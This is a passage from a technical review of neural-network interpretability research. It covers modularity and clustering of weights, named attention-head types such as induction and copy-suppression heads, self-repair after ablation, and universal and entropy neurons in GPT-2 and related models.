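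Bands can appear only in weights that have spatial extent, which rules out 1×1 convolutions and MLP layers. The rows and columns of a 3×3 filter correspond to relative positions in the image, so swapping its top and bottom rows would change what the neuron detects. Listing an MLP neuron's incoming weights in a column might produce stripes, but reordering the neurons in the previous layer would break them up without affecting the output. Reordering the channels of a banded layer leaves the bands within each filter intact. Weight banding therefore reflects the layout of the image and does not give the neurons positions relative to one another.

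### Finding modules in a graph of the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules in whole networks, including ones with no branches. They turned each network into a graph, with neurons as nodes and edges between connected neurons in adjacent layers. The strength of an edge is the absolute value of the weight or, for a pair of convolutional channels, the sum of the absolute values in the grid of weights between them.

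They then divided the nodes into k clusters and measured how much of the connection strength crossed the boundaries:

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the lines leaving cluster $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the strengths of the lines attached to each of its neurons. A line inside the cluster counts twice in this sum, once for each end.

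Suppose neurons a and b connect to neurons c and d in the next layer. Connections a–c and b–d have strength 3, while a–d and b–c have strength 1. With the clusters {a, c} and {b, d}, each cluster has a volume of 8, and the connections leaving it have a total strength of 2, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. With {a, d} and {b, c}, the n-cut is 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.5. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's volume that comes from connections leaving it, which is 25% for the better grouping and 75% for the worse one.

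Trying every grouping in a real network would take too long, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering. This method uses the graph to calculate a few coordinates for each neuron, then groups neurons that are close together. Strongly connected neurons tend to get similar coordinates. Unlike a neuron's index number, its coordinates reflect its connections and don't depend on the order in which neurons are stored.

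Rescaling a ReLU network's weights can change the graph built from them even when the network's output stays the same. Filan and colleagues therefore standardised the weights when they trained networks to be clusterable, but their main measurements use the trained weights without standardising them.

Clustering will find groups in almost any graph, so a null model is essential. For this, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled copies too. They made 50 copies of each smaller network and 100 of each network trained on ImageNet. The percentages below are their n-cuts divided by 12, the number of clusters they used.

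| Network | Training images | Strength leaving a cluster | After shuffling | Comparison with shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, no regularisation | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 83.5% | 84.7% | 5 of 5 networks beat all 50 |
| MLP, dropout and pruning | MNIST | 69.6% | 77.1% | 5 of 5 beat all 50 |
| Small convolutional network, dropout | MNIST | 89.1% | 89.2% | 0 of 5 beat all 50 |
| VGG, no regularisation | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 68.2% | 31.8% | 0 of 5 beat all 50 |
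| VGG, dropout and pruning | CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 66.5% | 5 of 5 beat all 50 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 65.0% | 68.4% | beat all 100 |
| Inception-V3 | ImageNet | 24.2% | 24.5% | beat 99 of 100 |

Dropout randomly switches neurons off during training, and pruning removes the smallest weights, here up to 90% of them. Using both produced some of the clearest clusters, but even in those MLPs, about 70% of a typical cluster's connection strength led out of it. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, described trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Inception-V3 has much better separated clusters, but those in its shuffled copies are almost as well separated, so the branches its designers built in probably account for most of the separation.

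A low n-cut can also be misleading. In some MLPs, the algorithm produced one by splitting off small groups of neurons that had almost no connections to the rest, and Filan and colleagues retrained those networks. Results also depend on the number of clusters. Of 40 pruned MLPs, none had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled versions when divided into two clusters, but nearly all did when divided into four, seven or ten.

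The clusters seem to come from learning. MLPs trained on random images that they couldn't learn to label were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. MLPs that memorised a smaller random set without dropout were all more clusterable than their shuffled versions.

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when a network can compute different things independently. To test this, they trained MLPs on images of two digits side by side to output the last digit of the sum, so that each half of the image needed separate processing. In pruned networks, the share of connection strength leaving a cluster was 6 percentage points lower than in copies with shuffled weights. The difference was 1 point when both digits were always the same and the network only had to name them. With pictures of clothing, the corresponding differences were 3.4 and 2.9 points, which is much weaker support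 for the hypothesis.

### Whether the clusters have functions

Strong connections within a cluster don't show that it does one job, so Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared the part of each cluster in a given layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. Unusually many clusters caused large drops in accuracy when removed, although the average cluster was not always more important than a random group. A single optimised image could also often excite a whole cluster more strongly than a random group, which suggests that the cluster's neurons detect related things.

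The clusters did not correspond to the categories the networks were trained to recognise. The harm from removing a cluster was generally no more concentrated in particular categories than the harm from removing a random group. Hod and colleagues see their method as a way to find groups worth investigating, since it cannot identify what a group does.

Because this method uses absolute weights, it would tend to group the neuron for areas without colour with the colour detectors that suppress it. That is reasonable if a cluster means neurons that take part in the same computation, but not if it means neurons that respond to similar things.

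The clusters a method finds also depend on whether it groups units by upstream information, which concerns their inputs, or downstream information, which concerns their effect on the output. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (Lange et al., 2022) compared both kinds of method and found that methods of the same kind usually agreed, but there was little agreement between the two kinds. A layer may therefore have no single correct division into modules.

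### Modules in work from 2025 and 2026

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and divided into two clusters, the share was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division, and they concluded that ordinary networks are not modular. This is compatible with the results of Filan and colleagues, who mostly asked whether trained networks are more clusterable than shuffled ones, which can be true even when most of a network's clusters are heavily entangled.

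Golechha and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewards separate clusters. Because the order of neurons is arbitrary, they could assign each block of neighbouring indices to one cluster before training. The resulting networks had smaller circuits, which should make them easier to study, but their clusters were no more specialised. In an image classifier trained this way, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in the ordinary version also specialised in particular categories. In the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, one cluster alone usually couldn't make a correct prediction, with or without the extra term.

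Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found a similar gap between structure and function in a much simpler setting. They built networks from two modules, each of which received one handwritten digit, and varied the fraction p of possible connections between them. A standard measure of structural modularity for these networks is

$$Q=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

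Q is 0 when every possible connection between the modules exists and 0.5 when none do. At Q = 0.4, only one in nine of these connections remains. Even above this level, the modules specialised only weakly until Q neared its maximum, where specialisation rose sharply. Specialisation was also stronger when neurons or connections were scarce and when one digit gave little information about the other.

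*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another, that were trained to reduce the information shared between two groups of neurons. The groups developed different functions before they developed separate connections. Without this pressure, neurons took on mixed roles even though the memory task had two independent parts.

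Other constraints can produce modules without directly rewarding them. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), networks became modular when each neuron's noise increased with its activity. The analysis set the number of modules by the largest gap in the graph's eigenvalues instead of fixing it in advance. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks trained to choose the stronger of two noisy signals, with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons as in the brain. Neurons that favoured the same choice mainly excited one another and inhibited those that favoured the other. The analysis used a measure that takes the sign of each weight into account, because one based on absolute weights would have counted both kinds of connection as links.

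Neurons may also be the wrong units to cluster. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2026) uses a method that splits each layer's weights into smaller components, then groups components from different layers that tend to matter on the same inputs. This grouping recovered the known circuits in artificial models built to test it.

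## Attention heads named for what they attend to

It is hard to tell what a cluster of neurons does from its weights. Attention heads are easier to name, because researchers can read much of a head's behaviour from a table. For every token, the head calculates a set of weights that add up to 1 and determine how much it takes from each token it can access:

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

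Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at token j, $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token i gives to token j, and $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies. The table of all the $A_{ij}$ is the head's attention pattern. A head that always attends to the preceding token produces a line just below the table's diagonal, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) identifies a previous-token head from such a line.

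The rows and columns of a head's attention table have a meaningful order because swapping two tokens changes the text, but the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. So when Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared models that differed only in their random starting weights, in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, they had to match each head with the head in the same layer of the other model that had the most similar attention patterns.

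### Positional, syntactic and rare-word heads

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation models with 48 heads in the part that reads the English sentence. They call a head positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position, such as the preceding token, at least 90% of the time.

"Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention" (Voita et al., 2019) identifies syntactic heads by counting how often a head's largest attention weight connects two words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. Related words are often close together, so the paper compares each head with a rule that always guesses the most common distance between them. A head counts as syntactic if it is at least 10% more accurate than this rule. In one English–Russian model, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78%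 of the time, against 41% for the rule. The best head for finding a noun's adjective was right 74% of the time, barely better than the rule's 72%.

In each model, one head in the first layer mattered much more than the others in that layer, and it tended to attend to the least common words. This rare-word head has no fixed threshold. In a model trained on film subtitles, it picked the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon token.

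These types can overlap. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) describes separate statistical tests for each type of head in BERT, an early language model. On average, 71% of the syntactic heads also passed the test for attending to nearby tokens.

The named heads seem to be important. When Voita and colleagues trained a model to work with fewer heads, removing 38 of the 48 lowered its score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. Positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed. However, the remaining heads were still being trained while others were removed, and some ended up with several functions.

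### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "lamp" was followed by "fig" earlier, the head makes "fig" more likely after the next "lamp". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help.

Take the sequence "lamp fig road lamp fig road". Three kinds of head would attend to different places during the second half:

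| Current token | Previous-token head | Duplicate-token head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th (lamp) | 3rd (road) | 1st (lamp) | 2nd (fig) |
| 5th (fig) | 4th (lamp) | 2nd (fig) | 3rd (road) |
| 6th (road) | 5th (fig) | 3rd (road) | 4th (lamp) |

For a sequence of n tokens that appears twice, the induction score, also called the prefix-matching score, is the average weight on the places in the last column:

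$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}A_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

If a head gives these places weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it scores 0.8. A perfect previous-token head scores 0. (The appendix by Olsson and colleagues describes the score as attention to the tokens that "preceded" the earlier copies, but this seems to be a slip, since induction requires the ones that followed.)

An induction head must also copy, which means raising the score of the token it attends to. Researchers can test this on examples or estimate it from the weights. The estimate uses the eigenvalues λ of the matrix that maps the attended token to its effect on the output. This matrix strengthens directions with positive eigenvalues and reverses those with negative ones. The copying score is $\sum\lambda/\sum|\lambda|$, so eigenvalues of 3, 1 and −1 give 3/5 = 0.6. In small models without MLP layers, the estimate from the weights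 agreed well with the tests on examples.

The simplest induction circuit requires two heads in different layers. In the sequence "lamp fig ... lamp", a previous-token head first adds information to the residual stream at "fig" that the preceding token was "lamp". At the second "lamp", the induction head uses this information to attend to "fig" and copy it as the predicted next token. A previous-token head is therefore often part of an induction circuit.

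The number of heads counted as induction heads depends on the cutoff. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly 30, score at least 0.3, and that some reach 0.98. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only seven of 1,024 heads in a closely related model, because it requires a head to be in the top 5% for both attention and copying. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would pass by chance.

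A head with a high induction score can also do more than induction. Olsson and colleagues found a head with an induction score of 0.85 that attends to the matching words when the same sentence appears in English, French and German. Another, which scored 0.94, sorts made-up phrases into categories by attending to earlier examples of the same category. Both meet the definition of an induction head, but someone who had seen them only on these tasks might have called them a translation head and a classification head.

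### One head, several names

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small has several names. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found it while studying sentences like "When Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to", where the next word should be "Anna". They explained the model's behaviour on these sentences with 26 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

"Interpretability in the Wild" looked for heads that affect the answer directly by replacing a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. It blocked any effect through other heads and measured the change in the gap between the scores of the two names in the original sentence. Three "name mover" heads raised the correct name's score. Their average attention weight on that name was 0.59, and they copied whatever name they attended to.

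Head 10.7 attends to names in much the same way but lowers their scores, so Wang and colleagues called it a negative name mover. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes the head's role more generally as making the model less likely to repeat tokens from the text.

Ortu and colleagues called head 10.7 a factual recall head because it helps the model give a true answer after a false statement. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this with prompts that make a false claim, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then ask for the correct answer. When they multiplied the attention that 10.7 and a similar head gave to the false answer by ten, the number of true answers rose from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. When the prompts made true claims instead, the same change reduced the share of correct answers to below 70%, which should not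 happen if the heads suppress only falsehoods. "Copy suppression" is therefore the better name, although the head does help with facts when the text contains a falsehood.

| Basis for the name | Finding about head 10.7 | Resulting type |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | attends to names earlier in the sentence | resembles a name mover |
| Weights | lowers the score of what it attends to | copy suppression |
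| Effect on the name task | works against the correct name | negative name mover |
| Effect after a false statement | favours the true answer | factual recall |
| Analogy with human thought | affects how information about names moves | in-context identification |

The last row comes from *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey that sorts published head types into four stages of human problem-solving.

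### Types borrowed from human cognition

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, also use categories from human cognition, but they apply one test to every head, whereas Zheng and colleagues bring together types that other researchers found with different methods. The two schemes match only roughly:

| Stage in the survey | Examples of heads | Closest functions in *Cognitive Mirrors* |
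|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recalling | memory heads | knowledge recall |
| In-context identification | previous-token, syntactic, rare-word and name mover heads | retrieval, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding |
| Latent reasoning | induction and successor heads | calculation, logical reasoning, inference, decision-making |
| Expression preparation | heads that amplify the chosen answer | none |

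The survey is useful as an index, but its stages are too loosely defined to classify a new head. Zheng and colleagues list subject and relation heads, which pick out what a sentence is about, under in-context identification, but put the same heads under knowledge recalling when they explain the name task. Their explanation also ends with an amplification head, a type from work on multiple-choice questions that is not among the seven classes Wang and colleagues found.

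Ma and colleagues built CogQA, a dataset of 570 questions divided into 3,402 subquestions. GPT-4o wrote the subquestions and labelled each with one of the eight functions in the table, and human annotators checked them. The researchers then recorded every head's output in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families as the models answered. They trained a classifier to predict each subquestion's function from these outputs and calculated how much each head contributed to the predictions.

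A head could contribute without performing the function. One that responds to digits, for instance, would help to identify calculation questions even if it calculated nothing. Ma and colleagues therefore also suppressed the top heads for each function and compared the effect with suppressing an equal number of random heads. The "accuracy" they report is the percentage of answers that stayed similar to the original ones:

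| Model and function | Random heads suppressed | Identified heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, retrieval | 84.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B, decision-making | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B, calculation | 69.7% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, logical reasoning | 20.3% | 21.9% |
| Yi-1.5-6B, knowledge recall | 38.4% | 41.4% |

The first two rows are more typical, and in most cases the identified heads mattered much more than random ones. It is less clear that they are specific to one function. In Llama3.1-8B, suppressing the retrieval heads left 33.3% of the knowledge-recall answers similar, while suppressing the recall heads left 38.4%. By this measure, suppressing the retrieval heads damaged recall slightly more, but a second measure of similarity showed the opposite. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing each group clearly did more harm to that group's own function.

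Here too, the number of heads counted for each function depends on the cutoff. In Llama3.1-8B, 3.4% of heads have an importance above 0.01 for inference, the smallest share of any function. When Ma and colleagues instead set the cutoff where each function's importance curve levels off, they counted 139 heads for inference and 59 for calculation. They acknowledge that they assume each head has one function, although it may have several.

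### Heads with several jobs

Most attention heads in GPT-2 small probably perform more than one task. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to examine the ten features most associated with each of the model's 144 heads. All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% perform at least two tasks. This estimate depends on the SAEs and on human judgement about which features are related, but there is separate evidence for head 10.2. That head seemed to copy digits and also to predict strings of encoded characters at the end of web addresses, and removing it harmed both tasks more than removing any other head in its layer.

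Successor heads predict the next item in a series, such as Tuesday after Monday. *Successor Heads* (2023) reports that one such head also completes acronyms, copies earlier tokens and predicts numbers larger than a number already in the text. Removing a head like this disrupts all of these tasks.

Evidence from training also suggests that the types reflect real differences between heads. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked a measure of each head's complexity while a two-layer model trained. Clustering the resulting curves reproduced the types they had assigned from the heads' behaviour. The two induction heads still differed from each other, and one was more important for code.

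Types of head that appear in one model may not appear in a retrained copy. In an eight-layer model, Bali and colleagues found near-perfect matches across copies for heads in the first layer, but the average similarity fell to about 0.70 in layer 5. A standard change to the optimiser that keeps weights small made the heads considerably more consistent.

### Heads that seem to take over

When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, other heads took over more of their function. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one of these backups, head 10.6, adds only 0.07 to the correct name's lead over the other name in the intact model, but 0.21 once the main name movers are removed.

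*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation between whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout. This is surprising because dropout would be an obvious cause of such backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that, for many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B, the model partly compensates when a head is removed.

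Some apparent self-repair may just be suppression that stops when its target is removed. Suppose a name mover adds 3 points to a name and a copy-suppression head responds by subtracting 1, for a total of 2. Without the name mover, there is nothing to suppress and the total is 0. The loss is 2 points instead of 3, which looks as if another head had supplied the missing point. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name task to two copy-suppression heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair largely reflects opposition already present in the intact model.

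But suppression can't explain all of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that, after ten heads that retrieve answers from the text were removed from GPT-2 XL, changes in MLP layers and in heads other than copy-suppression heads supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 points of repair. Even when a head does take over, "backup" describes what it does in a damaged model, which may differ from what it does in the intact one.

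### Types that depend on the topic or language

A head's behaviour can also vary with the input, partly because some neurons can switch heads off. *CateKV* (2026) reports that one classification of heads, by how steadily they attend to the same tokens, hardly changed across 200 text samples. But all the samples came from Wikipedia, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of text.

Campregher and colleagues used their false-statement prompts to compare heads across topics. In GPT-2, the strength of the main heads varied with the topic, but each consistently favoured either the true answer or the false one. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, some heads favoured the true answer on some topics and the false one on others. Head 24.5 favoured the false answer when it was a location and the true one when it was a language. Its average effect across all prompts was only 0.03, with a standard deviation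 of 0.78, so researchers who looked only at averages would probably have ignored it. Two models from different families are not enough to show that size causes the difference.

The evidence for language-specific heads is weaker. Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, switched off heads one at a time in the last 12 or so layers of Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, and gave it the same 500 questions in English and Hindi. Some heads affected accuracy in only one language, some in both and some in neither. A single answer changes accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and Naufil reports no test of whether the differences could be due to chance. Where switching off a head had no effect, other heads may have compensated for it.

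*Focusing on Language* (2025) covers several models and more languages, and reports both language-specific heads and general heads that matter for all the languages. In one experiment, the prompt gave a woman's profession in one language and contradicted it in another. The researchers varied the strength of language-specific heads to shift the model's attention between the two. They tried four strengths and reported the one with the largest effect, which probably makes the heads look more influential than they usually are.

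## Universal neurons in GPT-2

An MLP neuron has no attention pattern to read, so matching neurons between two models is harder than matching attention heads. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues tried to match neurons across five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random starting weights. Each copy has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 in total. The order of the neurons is arbitrary, so their index numbers can't be used to match them.

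*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compares copies of GPT-2 trained from different random seeds. It calls a neuron universal if the other copies have neurons that are active on the same inputs. The paper predicts that universal neurons will be easier to interpret than the rest, and sorts them into families much as the Circuits researchers did for InceptionV1.

### Matching neurons by their activations

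Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on the same 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and calculated the correlation between each neuron in copy a and every neuron in the other four. Correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the activations, so two neurons can match perfectly even if one is always ten times as active as the other. With so many tokens, two neurons are unlikely to match only because the sample contained few of the inputs on which they differ.

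A high correlation can still mislead. The best of 98,304 candidates will look fairly good even if none of them is a true counterpart. A layer can also contain the same information as a neuron without any single neuron representing it. To measure how good a match to expect in these cases, the researchers replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of them, which is roughly a random rotation of the layer. They then looked for the best match among the mixtures. The excess correlation of neuron i is

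$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m\in\{b,c,d,e\}}\left(\max_j\rho_{i,j}^{a,m}-\max_j\bar\rho_{i,j}^{a,m}\right)$$

where $\rho_{i,j}^{a,m}$ is the correlation with neuron j of copy m and $\bar\rho_{i,j}^{a,m}$ is the correlation with mixture j. Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four copies average 0.75 and its best matches among the mixtures average 0.2. Its excess correlation is 0.55. A neuron with averages of 0.8 and 0.4 scores only 0.4, although its matches are better. Averaging over four copies also stops one lucky match from deciding the result.

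In copy a, 1,253 neurons (1.27% of the total) had an excess correlation above 0.5, though the paper also gives the share as 1.23%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that larger models might have a smaller share of universal neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small have the same number of neurons. Those two models differ in their training data and in whether training used dropout.

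The 0.5 cutoff has no principled basis, as the researchers acknowledge. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (*Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, 2025) repeated the analysis on five copies of GPT-2 small using 5 million tokens. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.33% of neurons were universal with a cutoff of 0.4, 5.71% with 0.5 and 2.41% with 0.6. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Nandan and colleagues compared two models at a time instead of averaging over four. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point in training were still universal later.

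### Families based on activations

Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that each detect a single feature. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort them.

| Family | Active on | Usual layers (counting from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | one word or part of a word | 0–1 |
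| Alphabet (a kind of unigram neuron) | a single letter and, less strongly, tokens that begin with it | as for unigram neurons |
| Previous-token | whatever follows a certain kind of token, such as a comma | 4–6 |
| Position | certain positions in the text, regardless of the token | 0–2 |
| Syntax | negation, plurals, verb forms | throughout the network |
| Semantic | a topic or context, such as medical abstracts or places in Canada | no single range given |

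Each test labels every token yes or no, for example according to whether it contains a digit. Some labels came from the vocabulary and others from spaCy, a program that identifies parts of speech and grammatical relations. The score is the share of the variance in a neuron's activations that the label explains:

$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here v is the neuron's activation, y is the label and β is the share of tokens labelled yes. Suppose a text has ten tokens, two of them commas, and a neuron has activations of 5 and 3 on the commas and 0 elsewhere. The total variance is 2.76. The variance is 1 among the commas and 0 among the other tokens, which gives a weighted average of 0.2. The comma label therefore explains 1 − 0.2/2.76, or about 93%, of the variance. If the neuron also had an activation of 4 on two of the other tokens, the label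 would explain only 36%.

The researchers looked for previous-token neurons by shifting the labels by one token and rerunning the same tests. To find position neurons, they measured how much information a neuron's activation gives about a token's position in the text.

Unigram neurons are the most common family, which is surprising because the model already starts with a separate vector for every token. These neurons may supplement that vector. Some respond differently to "an" as a whole word, at the start of a longer word, and in the middle of one. Alphabet neurons passed the cutoff for 18 of the 26 English letters.

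The tests can only find families for which someone has written a label. This is a particular problem for semantic neurons, since no standard program labels every topic or style. For these, Gurnee and colleagues used the texts' sources and some topics they had labelled by hand, and they expected to have missed many interpretable neurons.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) describes a way to find some such neurons without labels. Six attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small spread their attention widely, so their combined output is roughly an average of the preceding text. Gibson used the model's weights and one sample text to estimate how much each vocabulary token would raise or lower a neuron's input through these heads. For neuron 704, "favour", "colour" and "London" raise it, while "favor", "color" and "Texas" lower it, which suggests the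 neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method found more than 100 context-sensitive neurons, including some that were not active on the sample text, but the cutoff was again a matter of choice.

### Roles based on output weights

Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons by their effect on the model's prediction. A neuron adds a multiple of its output weights $w_{out}$ to the residual stream. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ later converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The product $z=W_Uw_{out}$ therefore estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score. The estimate ignores the neuron's effects through later layers, so it is most reliable near the end of the network.

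The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so z is too long to read for every neuron. Three statistics summarise its shape. Variance measures how widely the effects are spread around their mean μ. Skew shows whether the extreme effects are mostly positive or negative, and kurtosis is high when a few tokens account for most of the effect. With s as the standard deviation and V as the number of tokens,

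$$\text{skew}=\frac{1}{V}\sum_t\left(\frac{z_t-\mu}{s}\right)^3\qquad\text{excess kurtosis}=\frac{1}{V}\sum_t\left(\frac{z_t-\mu}{s}\right)^4-3$$

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), which uses the same statistics to tell whether a neuron promotes or suppresses a small set of tokens, explains that subtracting 3 gives a bell curve a score of 0. In an invented vocabulary of 100 tokens, the roles would look like this:

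| Role | Effect on the 100 tokens | Variance | Skew | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | raises 2 tokens by 5 | 0.49 | 6.9 | 45 |
| Suppression | lowers 2 tokens by 5 | 0.49 | −6.9 | 45 |
| Partition | raises 50 tokens by 1 and lowers 50 by 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| None | small effects that form a bell curve | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

In GPT-2 medium, one prediction neuron raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. One suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. One partition neuron raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't.

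Prediction neurons become more common after the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. This pattern was very similar in all five copies and in five Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Gurnee and colleagues interpret it as two stages, in which the model first computes which tokens are likely and then sharpens or corrects its prediction.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, applied the same roles to OLMo-7B, a newer model. They also found prediction and suppression neurons mostly in the final layers, and partition neurons there less consistently. More than 99% of the model's neurons (349,521 of 352,256) had none of these roles. The rest included 1,319 prediction neurons, 410 suppression neurons and 1,000 partition neurons. Gerstner and Schütze chose the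 number of partition neurons in advance and set the cutoff to match.

The distinction between prediction and suppression is also less clear in OLMo-7B. Each of its gated neurons multiplies two readings of the residual stream, so its activation can be strongly negative. A negative activation reverses the neuron's effect, so output weights that would otherwise promote a set of tokens suppress them instead. Gerstner and Schütze guessed the usual sign of each neuron's activation from its other weights, but did not consider the guess very trustworthy.

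### Entropy neurons and the final normalisation

Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful. Gurnee and colleagues therefore examined the neurons with the largest weights. Most were uninteresting, but neuron 23.945 (neuron 945 in layer 23) had the 15th largest weights in the model, yet its effect on the token scores had the lowest variance of any neuron. Layer 23 is the last layer, so no later layer could be using the neuron's output either.

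They suspected that it acts through the normalisation step just before the unembedding. This step subtracts the mean from the residual stream x and divides the result by its standard deviation:

$$p=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\frac{x-\bar x}{\text{sd}(x)}\right)$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If a neuron adds a large vector in a direction that $W_U$ maps to nearly zero, it hardly changes the scores directly, but it increases the standard deviation, which shrinks everything else.

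For example, suppose the part of the stream that $W_U$ reads has length 3 and puts one token 3 points ahead of its only rival, giving it a probability of 95%. If a neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to that part, the total length rises to $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, so normalisation shrinks the lead to 3/5 of its former size, or 1.8 points. The token's probability falls to 86%, but the token is still ahead.

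Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the activation of neuron 23.945 at increasingly high values, the average entropy rose sharply while the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. Neuron 22.2882, whose output weights point in nearly the opposite direction, lowered the entropy. But these activations were artificial, and in some cases increasing the activation of neuron 23.945 made the model more confident.

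Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the explanation more directly. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, both normally and with the scale of the final normalisation held fixed. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, but it greatly reduced the effect for six entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction. They also found that the unembedding maps about a dozen of the model's 768 dimensions almost to zero. Llama 2 7B and several other models had entropy neurons too.

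These neurons also seem to matter in normal use. Stolfo and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on inputs in which a 100-token passage appeared twice. The model was much more confident the second time because it could copy the first passage. When they prevented the activation of neuron 11.2378 from rising above its average in the first passage, entropy in the second fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. Limiting confidence slightly increases the loss when the model is right but avoids a very large loss when it would otherwise be confidently wrong. Disabling the main induction heads reduced the neuron's activation. This link motivated *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), which examines whether entropy neurons help regulate copying from the prompt.

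The clearest evidence comes from models without the normalisation step. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, gradually replaced every normalisation in GPT-2 with a fixed rescaling and continued training so the model could adapt. After this change, replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium with their averages had no effect on the loss. Extra training with the normalisation left in place also weakened these neurons but did not disable them. The altered model was more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86, although Baroni and colleagues think the loss of entropy neurons is probably not the only reason.

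### Neurons that turn attention heads down

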